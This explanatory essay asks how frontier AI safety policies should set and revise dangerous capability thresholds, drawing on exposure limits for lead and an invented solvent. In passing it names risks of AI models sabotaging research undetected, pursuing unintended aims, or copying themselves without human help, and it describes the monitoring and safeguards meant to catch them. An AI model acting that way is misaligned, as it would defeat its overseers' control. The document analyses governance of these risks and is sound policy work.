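# How dangerous capability thresholds for AI should be set and revised as evidence accumulates

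## What a threshold means in exposure limits and in AI safety policies

A dangerous capability threshold is a level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which the developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. Developers publish these thresholds in a frontier safety policy, a set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Under a typical threshold, once a model can seriously help a person with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon, the developer must strengthen the model's safeguards or withhold it.

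For decades, regulators have limited how much lead, benzene or ionising radiation a person may be exposed to. They have had to lower these limits, some of them several times, when better studies found harm at doses once thought harmless. AI developers have much less evidence for setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which are harder to measure than doses. How developers should set these thresholds and revise them as evidence changes depends on what a threshold is supposed to mark. The word has at least three meanings, which are easiest to distinguish in toxicology.

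### Dose, harm and limit

A dose is the amount of a substance that a body takes in. For substances in the air, regulators usually work with a concentration over a set time, such as milligrams per cubic metre averaged over an eight-hour shift. The dose-response curve is the relation between the dose and the frequency or severity of harm, and this relation exists whether or not anyone has measured it. An exposure limit is the highest dose or concentration that a regulator decides to allow.

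Suppose an invented solvent, tarrine, causes kidney disease in some workers who breathe it, and 50 people in every 1,000 get the same disease without it. The body completely clears small amounts, so tarrine causes no disease at concentrations up to 2 milligrams per cubic metre. Each additional milligram per cubic metre gives the disease to 2 more workers in every 1,000. The *true threshold*, the level below which there is no added harm, is then 2 milligrams per cubic metre.

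Nobody in the story knows this. The researchers have one study, which compares 1,000 workers who breathe tarrine with 1,000 who do not. Two groups of that size can easily differ by almost 20 cases by chance, so the researchers could not tell a smaller excess from noise. The study's *detection limit*, the smallest harm it could have shown, is therefore about 20 extra cases in 1,000, and tarrine does that much harm only at 12 milligrams. If the exposed workers breathe 8 milligrams, the researchers will probably report no significant effect, even though tarrine is making 12 in every 1,000 of those workers ill.

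After weighing the study, a margin of safety and the cost of ventilation, the regulator sets the exposure limit at 6 milligrams. This limit is a *trigger*, a level at which someone must act. Here, the employer must clean the air or stop the work. At 6 milligrams, tarrine harms 8 workers in every 1,000, so if 50,000 people work at the limit, 400 of them will get kidney disease from the solvent even though every employer obeys the law. A more cautious regulator using the same study might have divided 12 milligrams by ten and set the limit at 1.2, which is below the true threshold and harms nobody. Either regulator could call its limit "the threshold".

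Years later, a study with 10,000 workers in each group brings the detection limit down to about 6 extra cases in 1,000, which tarrine causes at 5 milligrams. Harm is now visible at a dose that the law permits. Nothing has changed in the body, where the true threshold is still 2. The exposure limit is still 6 as well, and it will stay there until someone moves it. (For some substances there may be no true threshold to find, because the curve runs all the way down to a dose of zero.)

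In AI, ability takes the place of dose. A true threshold would be a level of ability below which a model adds no risk. The harm that matters is often uplift, meaning how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with working without it. The detection limit is the smallest uplift a developer's tests could have shown. A capability threshold in a safety policy is a trigger, and like the limit for tarrine, it can be above or below either the true threshold or the detection limit.

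### How a frontier safety policy works

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, issued the first such policy in September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. Later policies and debates took the word "intolerable" from these commitments. It sets a high bar, since a risk can be real without being intolerable. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later counted twelve developers with such policies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these voluntary policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, and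 California now requires large developers to publish one.

The policies use different terms but follow much the same steps. They start with a threat model, a specific account of how an AI system could lead to disaster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes one about people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want a chemical or biological weapon but lack the skill to make it. Another is about a well-funded team that wants to develop a new weapon and would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

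The developer derives the capability threshold from the threat model, setting it at the level of ability that would make the scenario realistic. For the people with basic training, that is a model able to "significantly help" them obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. For the team, it is a model that can "functionally substitute" for the expert they cannot hire. Neither phrase contains a number, so somebody has to judge, for example, what counts as significant help.

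The developer then evaluates the model. No company can let volunteers build a real weapon to see whether the model helps, so testers rely on expert opinion and on stand-ins such as exam questions, laboratory planning tasks and simulated attacks. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. A model that fails on a single attempt may succeed when the tester gives it many attempts and keeps the best, or tells it to reason step by step. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its own evaluations had lacked these basic techniques, though it believed the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. A model that passes a test has the ability being tested, but one that fails may still have it, because the testers' methods may not have brought it out.

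If the model has reached the threshold, the policy calls for safeguards, which depend on the threat model. Security measures keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it without any restriction. Other measures limit what users can get out of the model. Anthropic lists automatic filters on conversations, special access for trusted users whose work the filters would block, and payments to people who report ways around them. Still other safeguards, such as monitoring and code review, guard against the model's own conduct inside the company. The same rating can require different safeguards for different capabilities. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's policy, a "High" rating in biology triggers both security controls and protection against misuse, while a "High" rating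 for AI self-improvement triggers only security controls.

The last step is to decide whether to train the model further, release it or hold it back. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make this decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other available models and tools. Google DeepMind has a similar process. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, identifies several improvements in the company's latest policy but finds that it still relies on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

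### The thresholds in force in December 2026

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, uses Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risk unless the company adds protections. When it sharpened the definitions, Google DeepMind (2025) said the levels were for "the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance". That year it also added a level for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, plausibly causing severe harm. In April 2026 the company introduced another type, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains. The company also applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level, where the strictest protection starts.

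Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* briefly defines High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capability as one that "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". The criteria for cybersecurity are more concrete. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks through flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) against many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal.

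OpenAI had to apply this definition in the summer of 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not "rule out" Critical capability in an unreleased model, Astra. The company based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Without waiting for a firmer answer, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions by itself.

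*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's wider monitoring system added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. OpenAI also paused one form of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, partly because of a separate security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The commentary on the framework's 2025 text had noted that it did not specify the responses to Critical thresholds, and OpenAI was still defining security requirements in the weeks when it needed them. It has since promised to revise the framework.

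On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared the model the first to meet the Critical threshold. For the previous twenty-five days, OpenAI had acted because its tests could not rule out that the model met it. This trigger is stricter than the written one, because it can apply well before anyone can show that a model meets the threshold.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds. Two are the weapons thresholds already described, and a third covers AI systems that could sabotage important work without anyone noticing. The fourth, for automated research and development (R&D), is met if a model could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. It is also met by "dramatic acceleration", which means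 that the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, that automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and that the trend seems likely to speed up further.

Anthropic uses an example to explain what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Progress has doubled when a single year brings the gain of two such years, which is 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough, since twice the input to research does not necessarily give twice the progress.

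Crossing the threshold has less strict consequences than the word suggests. At this level, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, use AI systems to search those logs for signs of trouble, and publish risk reports with outside review. The policy also recommends tougher measures for the whole industry, including security that could withstand theft by the most capable states, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has, or is about to have, a model past this threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

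*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic states that the R&D threshold is met, based on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the threshold allows for expected as well as observed progress.

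It is much less clear when the crossing happened. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR had access to the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed what it called an "early warning threshold", although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

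## The argument that a capability threshold assumes a safe level

A developer that sets a capability threshold also decides how to treat every model below it: the company may go on developing or selling such a model without the stronger safeguards. That permission seems to assume that models below the threshold are safe enough. There is a general argument that the assumption will often turn out to be wrong:

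1. Below a capability threshold, a frontier safety policy requires no extra safeguards.
2. A developer is justified in requiring none only if the risk below the threshold is acceptable.
3. The developer judged that risk acceptable on the evidence available when it wrote the threshold.
4. Later evidence often shows harm at lower levels than earlier evidence did.
5. So a threshold that stays fixed will tend to be too high.

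The argument does not depend on anyone having believed in a true threshold. The regulator who limited tarrine only had to judge from one small study that the remaining risk was acceptable, and a larger study later found harm below the limit. The fourth premise is a historical claim, supported mainly by the exposure limits for lead, benzene and radiation. The other three are about what AI developers do and mean, and each needs some correction.

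### Safeguards below the threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a capability threshold as a condition for going ahead with a risky activity. The developer may proceed if the model is below the threshold or has adequate safeguards. Developers also protect models below the threshold. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in May 2025, the company could release a model whose abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but it still had to apply a baseline called the AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) Standard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organises protections by the stage of a model's life. Researchers first work with the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The company then monitors it closely during internal use and adds protections against misuse when it releases the model.

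The first premise should therefore say that a policy requires nothing *beyond the baseline* for models below a threshold, and the second should be about the risk that remains with the baseline in place. The better the baseline protects against a given danger, the more this weakens the argument. General monitoring might catch a user who is slowly piecing together a weapon, even if nobody thought the model capable of helping. A filter that blocks only the requests its designers already thought dangerous probably would not. The baseline can also improve while the threshold stays the same, so the risk below the threshold may fall even as researchers discover new ways weak models can cause harm.

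Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes further than a baseline by requiring the company to publish a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, including those that have crossed no threshold. This at least gives the company a regular chance to notice harm from models below the thresholds. The policy also suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible for automated AI research. If safeguards increased in small steps, a developer would have to assume less about the safety of models just below each step.

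### Acceptable risk and the cost of safeguards

The developers' own words support the second premise well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, writes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that thresholds establish "clear boundaries for acceptable levels of risk". OpenAI writes that its thresholds show when models become "capable enough to meaningfully pose these risks", which suggests that weaker models do not. GovAI points out that until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

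Other descriptions of capability thresholds commit developers to a weaker claim. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) says that frontier safety policies use capability as a proxy for risk, and presume that a model above a certain level poses an unacceptable risk without protective measures. This does not imply that a model below that level poses an acceptable risk.

A developer could also put the threshold at the point where safeguards become worth their cost. Suppose a monitoring system costs $90 million a year and would prevent nine-tenths of the harm a model is expected to do. The system is worth its cost once the expected harm reaches $100 million a year, so the developer puts the threshold there. A model with an expected harm of $80 million a year falls below the threshold. The developer is claiming only that it would have to spend $90 million to prevent $72 million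 of harm, not that the model is safe.

If that is what a threshold means, the second premise is false as stated, because the developer can decline to add safeguards while finding the risk acceptable only in the sense that it is too expensive to reduce. But the conclusion hardly changes. Suppose later evidence shows that models of this kind do twice as much harm as the developer thought. The model below the threshold now has an expected harm of $160 million, and monitoring would prevent $144 million of it, which is more than monitoring costs, so the threshold is too high. A threshold based on cost can also become too high without new evidence of harm. If the price of monitoring falls to $45 million, the threshold should fall to $50 million of expected harm. The developer pays for the safeguards, while most of the harm falls on other people, so a company that weighed only its own losses would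 set the threshold far too high from the start.

Other industries often use two risk thresholds to separate acceptability from cost. Koessler and colleagues give the example of nuclear power in the United Kingdom, where the regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and as "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics complain that this rule is vague and can stifle innovation, but it makes clear the operator's duties to the public on either side of each threshold.

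AI policies usually do not make clear which of these lines a capability threshold resembles. If it resembles the upper line, models just below it still pose a risk that the developer ought to keep reducing, and the developer needs a separate justification for stopping at the baseline. If it resembles the lower line, the developer is claiming that the risk below it is broadly acceptable, and the second premise is correct.

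Anthropic's current policy relies less on the idea of an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped the old wording, and the company's risk reports must now explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. The company must make this judgement again in each report, for a whole set of models and safeguards. The industry has not agreed on how to make it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit among the issues its members are still working on, and adds that settling them "requires inclusive public discourse".

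### Thresholds that began as placeholders

The third premise assumes that developers had judged the risk below each threshold when they wrote it, but sometimes they had not. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more tests and faster preparation of stronger safeguards but does not automatically require those safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had been trying to "establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". It had since decided that the abilities it first chose did not require the stronger safeguards.

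Google DeepMind acknowledged the same problem from the beginning. Its 2025 policy included thresholds for misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's statement that these thresholds were "exploratory and intended for illustration only". For that reason, Google DeepMind gave them no criteria for acceptable risk.

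Calling a threshold a placeholder is a weak defence, because if nobody has judged the risk below it, there is even less reason to think that risk acceptable. The use of placeholders is a stronger objection to the argument's conclusion, because a guess can be too high or too low, and Anthropic came to believe that its guess had been too low. Koessler and colleagues give a reason to expect other cases like this. In 2024 they observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and seldom asked how likely that was. A threshold based only on possibility can be stricter than the risk warrants, since malicious people may lack access to the model, or society may have improved its defences.

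Besides its fourth premise, the argument therefore requires that later evidence reveal harm below the old thresholds more often, or by a wider margin, than it reveals that the thresholds were too cautious. Past exposure limits are weak evidence for this if people mainly study limits that were lowered.

The word "fixed" in the conclusion is also a problem because many AI thresholds have no number in them. The wording of a vague threshold can stay the same for years while the level of ability that triggers it rises or falls. Pistillo mentions the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which reasonable observers could interpret differently. A company that learned of new dangers could read such a phrase more strictly without changing the text. Under commercial pressure, it could also read the phrase more loosely, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

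### Stating how much risk is acceptable

A developer can make the assumption explicit by publishing its *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. American aviation rules, for instance, require that the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Anyone can dispute that number, and investigators can compare it with the actual rate of such failures.

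Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, looked for statements of this kind in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each policy on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others reviewed them. They weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four areas that counted equally towards the overall score. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%.

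The companies scored worse on risk tolerance. Meta came first with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and the other nine scored below 10%. The policies did better at describing severity alone. Meta received 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. xAI gave a figure for misuse, "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages". OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

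No policy combined severity with a probability, and no company scored above 10% on that criterion. xAI's figure doesn't show whether the company would accept a one in ten chance of a hundred deaths or only a one in a million chance. Almost no company described seeking outside advice on how much risk to accept.

These scores measure documents, so a company with careful internal practices and a short policy would score badly. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard on purpose and acknowledge that some scores were matters of judgement. The finding about probability is less open to dispute than most, since a policy either states a probability or does not. A good score would prove little about whether a threshold is in the right place because, as they point out, a company could define its capability thresholds clearly and still set them too high to catch dangerous models.

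Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the version they scored. The new text describes catastrophic risk in terms of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", but it still does not say what probability of such an outcome would be too high. OpenAI now has two frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with its legal obligations, notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently, so an outsider would have to ask which definition applies to a given threshold.

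### From a risk tolerance to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from a risk tolerance, which they call a risk threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then builds a risk model, their name for a threat model, and uses it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that tolerance. That level becomes the capability threshold. The same model helps to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

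As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model leads to a successful biological attack. It estimates that 50 people a year will try to use the model this way. The model can then raise each person's chance of success by at most about 1 in 50,000, since 50 such increases add up to 1 in 1,000. The capability threshold is the level of ability that gives this much uplift. If filters stopped nine out of ten of these people, the company could allow an uplift of 1 in 5,000.

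Now suppose an intelligence agency tells the company that 500 people a year are likely to try. Without the filters, the permissible uplift falls to 1 in 500,000, so the capability threshold must also fall, even though the company's view of what is acceptable has not changed. If the company had published only the capability threshold, nobody outside could have worked out that the agency's estimate required a lower one.

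Numbers like these are hard to get because there have been few incidents to learn from and the worst outcomes are rare by nature. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. The Frontier Model Forum gives similar reasons for preferring capability thresholds, which developers can at least test for. Koessler and colleagues agree that tests of capability are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. Until those estimates improve, they want a risk tolerance to inform the choice of capability thresholds but not determine it.

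They see advantages in writing the tolerance down even when estimates are poor. A company that has already built a model has strong incentives to find its risk acceptable, and a tolerance set in advance makes that harder. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also show whether the company had been stricter about cyberattacks than about biological weapons. The danger is that the company will instead work to produce a low estimate. As one remedy, they suggest having different assessors estimate separate steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, which makes the total harder to manipulate.

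Someone still has to choose the limit, and other industries don't share a single figure to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Choosing a limit involves contested judgements about the value of lives and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make this choice, but note that companies already make it implicitly every time they release a model.

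Koessler and colleagues also recommend a check for when capability thresholds "miss the mark or become outdated". Before a major decision, a company can estimate the risk of the particular model and compare it with the company's risk tolerance, regardless of the capability threshold. They would still let a company keep a threshold that failed this check if the capability brought large benefits or there was good reason to distrust the estimate. But a company that had published its tolerance would have to say which reason it was relying on.

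## Lead and the limits of what studies could detect

US health authorities have repeatedly lowered the official level for lead in children's blood, so lead is an obvious test of the claim that old limits tend to be too high. Lead damages the developing brain. Doctors measure a child's exposure in micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). In the 1960s, the US threshold for excessive lead absorption in children was 60 µg/dL. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now recommends follow-up at 3.5 µg/dL. The years and levels below come from Ruckart, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value*.

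| Year | Level (µg/dL) | Official term | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 60 | None recorded | Visible poisoning |
| 1970 | 40 | Undue or increased lead absorption | Finding children before they fell ill |
| 1975 | 30 | Undue or increased lead absorption | Early signs of damage in the blood |
| 1985 | 25 | Elevated blood lead level | Signs in the blood and the first studies of intelligence |
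| 1991 | 10 | Level of concern | Studies that followed children from birth |
| 2012 | 5 | Reference value | Highest 2.5% of young children, 2007–2010 |
| 2021 | 3.5 | Reference value | Highest 2.5% of young children, 2015–2018 |

Doctors and health departments use these levels to decide when to act on a child's exposure. The levels are not strictly exposure limits, because no company had to keep a child's blood below them. But they were easy to read as the point where harm began, and for decades the best-known expert on lead taught that such a point existed.

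### Kehoe's case for a safe level

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Workers who made the compound soon began to hallucinate and die. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts at least 13 deaths and more than 300 men who became psychotic. General Motors hired Robert Kehoe, a young physician at the University of Cincinnati, to investigate. He remained the leading American authority on lead into the 1960s, and the lead industry built his laboratory, paid nearly all his salary and financed most of his research.

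In 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference on whether leaded petrol endangered the public. The critics had good reasons to worry but little data. Kehoe promised that the companies would stop selling the fuel if anyone could show "an actual danger to the public", but said they should not give up such a useful product on the basis of opinion. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains why this offer favoured the industry. The fuel would stay on sale until somebody proved harm, and the industry would control most of the research that might prove it. In 1926 an expert committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease and asked for the investigation to continue. The Public Health Service left that work to the industry.

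Kehoe's research gave him arguments for a safe level. He found lead in the blood of workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle the compound, and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that these men worked in a lead plant, he went to a village outside Mexico City and found lead in the residents too. He also measured how much lead volunteers took in and excreted, and concluded that the two usually came into balance. He reported that nobody had found lead poisoning in young children with less than 0.08 milligrams of lead per 100 grams of blood, which is a little over 80 µg/dL.

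The balance between intake and excretion shows only that the amount of lead in the body stops rising, and that amount may still be harmful. The figure of 80 is weak for a different reason. Kehoe defined lead poisoning by its clinical symptoms, so he could detect only illness severe enough for a doctor to diagnose, and a child whose only injury was slightly slower thinking would have counted as healthy.

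### Patterson and the missing control group

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), made the first serious scientific challenge to the claim that lead was normal. While measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth, he found far more lead in his samples and chemicals than theory predicted. He built an ultra-clean laboratory to keep out stray lead, and became convinced that industry had contaminated the whole planet.

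In 1965 Patterson argued that researchers had confused typical levels of lead with natural ones. According to Caltech's *Lead*, a summary published that October, he estimated that the average American had 0.25 parts per million of lead in the blood, or roughly 25 µg/dL. Doctors at the time recognised poisoning at 0.5 to 0.8 parts per million. He also estimated that the average body contained about 100 times as much lead as it would naturally. He had no uncontaminated people to test, so he inferred the natural level from the abundance of chemically related metals. He later examined mummies from before the Iron Age and tuna from the deep Pacific.

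Kehoe's comparison groups had the same problem, so he was comparing people with a lot of lead to people with somewhat less. The workers in Dayton had absorbed lead from their plant, and the Mexican villagers cooked and ate from pottery that contained it. According to Needleman, the chemicals, instruments and air in Kehoe's laboratory also added lead to his samples.

A later study shows how much harm such a comparison can miss. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* that a child with 30 µg/dL of lead in their blood scores 6.9 points lower on an IQ test than a similar child with 2.4 µg/dL, but only 1.1 points lower than one with 20 µg/dL. A researcher in the 1960s who treated children at 20 µg/dL as unexposed would therefore have missed most of the harm, no matter how large the study. Detecting the remaining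 1.1-point difference would have required about forty times as many children as detecting the full 6.9 points.

Patterson had not shown that typical lead levels made anyone ill. A substance can be 100 times more common than it was in nature and still do no harm, and Kehoe argued that this was true of lead. When a journal asked him to review Patterson's paper, he recommended publishing it so that readers could see its faults. He wrote that the human body seemed flexible enough to cope with the increase. Patterson thought a few thousand years of exposure was far too short for people to have evolved such a defence. Kehoe told a Senate committee that he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive. In 1966 Patterson told the same committee that the body responds to a poison along a continuum, with "no abrupt change between a response and no response".

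Needleman and Nriagu both plainly side with Patterson, but the flaw in Kehoe's comparison groups does not depend on anyone's motives. Once Patterson pointed it out, the old data could no longer support the claim that ordinary exposure was safe, though they did not show it was dangerous either. To find out, researchers had to study children who seemed well.

AI developers' earlier models can contaminate the baseline for testing new ones. If a company measures uplift by comparing volunteers who use its new model with volunteers who use last year's models, the test shows only what the new model adds. If each generation adds a little, every comparison may look reassuring while the total uplift, measured from before such models existed, becomes large. Judging models by marginal risk has this weakness unless the developer also keeps an estimate of the total.

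### Needleman's study of children who seemed well

The levels of the 1970s and 1980s were meant to catch children before they became visibly ill. Lead interferes with the production of haemoglobin, and a compound called protoporphyrin then builds up in red blood cells. Doctors could measure protoporphyrin cheaply, so the CDC used it for screening alongside blood lead. But the test misses many children with blood lead below about 25 µg/dL, so when the CDC lowered its level to 10 µg/dL in 1991, it had to recommend measuring lead directly instead.

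Harm to intelligence is harder to detect than a change in the blood. A doctor cannot tell that a child would have scored four points higher without lead. Blood tests also mainly reflect recent exposure, so a child who absorbed a lot of lead at age two may have a normal result at seven. Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist in Boston, collected baby teeth instead, because they store lead for years.

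In 1979 Needleman and his colleagues reported a study of lead in the teeth of first- and second-grade pupils in Chelsea and Somerville, two towns near Boston. More than 2,000 children gave a tooth. The researchers compared 58 children with high lead levels to 100 with low levels. None of these children had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. After adjustment for differences such as the mother's intelligence, the high-lead group scored about four and a half points lower on an IQ test. They also did worse on tests of attention and language. Teachers who did not know the lead results rated over 2,000 pupils, and the higher the pupils' lead levels were, the more distractible and disorganised behaviour the teachers reported.

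Earlier blood tests, available for some of these children, averaged about 36 µg/dL in the high group and about 24 in the low group. The "low-lead" children had roughly as much lead as Patterson's average American, and the study could not show what harm that amount had done to them.

The study became important evidence for removing lead from petrol. Claire Ernhart, a psychologist who ran her own study of lead in Cleveland, criticised its methods in the early 1980s. In 1991 she and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. Both had served as expert witnesses for the lead industry. They suspected that he had chosen which children to exclude and which other influences to adjust for in a way that produced the result he wanted.

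Needleman had by then moved to the University of Pittsburgh, which held public hearings in 1992. The hearing board found no misconduct but criticised how he had described the selection of children. A federal investigation also found no misconduct, though it required him to correct errors in the published article. Needleman reported that the association remained when he put the excluded children back.

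With only 158 children in the main comparison, the choice of whom to exclude can greatly affect the result, so the criticism deserved an answer even though the charge of misconduct failed. The best answer came from studies begun in the 1980s, in which researchers in several cities measured children's blood lead from birth or infancy and tested their intelligence later. *Testing Lead's Limits* (Mead, 2008) reports that these studies linked levels of 10 µg/dL and above with lower test scores, which prompted the CDC to cut its level from 25 to 10.

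### The pooled analysis of 2005

Most children in those studies had more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood. Lanphear and colleagues wrote that the CDC and the World Health Organization had already acknowledged seeing no threshold for harm, but that too few studies included children below 10 µg/dL to support firm conclusions. The new level of 10 was therefore close to the lowest at which the evidence of the time could show harm.

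To study the effects of lower blood lead levels, they contacted the investigators of all eight studies of this kind begun before 1995 and obtained data from seven. Four were in the United States and the others in Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia. The seven studies had followed a total of 1,333 children from birth or infancy to between 5 and 10 years of age. The analysis related each child's IQ to the blood lead measured closest to the test, and adjusted for the study site, the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight, and a score for how stimulating the home was. Only 244 of the children had blood lead below 10 at every measurement.

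| Increase in blood lead (µg/dL) | Estimated IQ loss (95% confidence interval) | Average loss per µg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 points (2.4 to 5.3) | 0.51 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 points (1.2 to 2.6) | 0.19 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 points (0.7 to 1.5) | 0.11 |

Each additional microgram of lead per deciliter of blood does the most damage when levels are lowest. In the fitted curve, IQ falls by 2.7 points for every unit increase in the natural logarithm of blood lead, so a rise from 5 to 10 µg/dL lowers IQ by about 1.9 points, as does a rise from 10 to 20. More than half of the total loss between 2.4 and 30 µg/dL occurs below 10 µg/dL, the CDC's level of concern at the time.

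A logarithmic curve always has this shape, so the table alone does not prove that each microgram does more harm at low levels. Lanphear and colleagues chose the curve after finding that a more flexible one, which assumed no particular shape, followed nearly the same path. They also fitted separate straight lines to different groups. Among the 103 children who had never reached 7.5 µg/dL, each additional microgram was associated with a loss of 2.94 points, compared with 0.16 points among the rest. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.015). When they divided the children at 10 µg/dL instead, the slope was again steeper in the lower group, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.10).

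The researchers found "no evidence of a threshold", but their data could not rule one out at very low levels because only about one child in twenty had less than 2.4 µg/dL at the time of the test. The logarithmic curve also cannot hold all the way to zero, because it would then imply an infinite loss.

Ernhart had contributed the Cleveland data and helped plan the analysis, but she withdrew from authorship because she disagreed with the conclusions. In *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006), she objected that the team had chosen the one of four blood lead measures with the strongest link to IQ. Among children who had stayed below 10 or 7.5, the other three measures showed no significant association. She also noted that two-thirds of the 103 children in the lowest group came from a single study in Rochester, New York, and suspected that poor measurement of home life had made lead look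 more harmful than it was. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* (2006) that they had agreed beforehand on the rule for choosing a measure, with Ernhart's participation.

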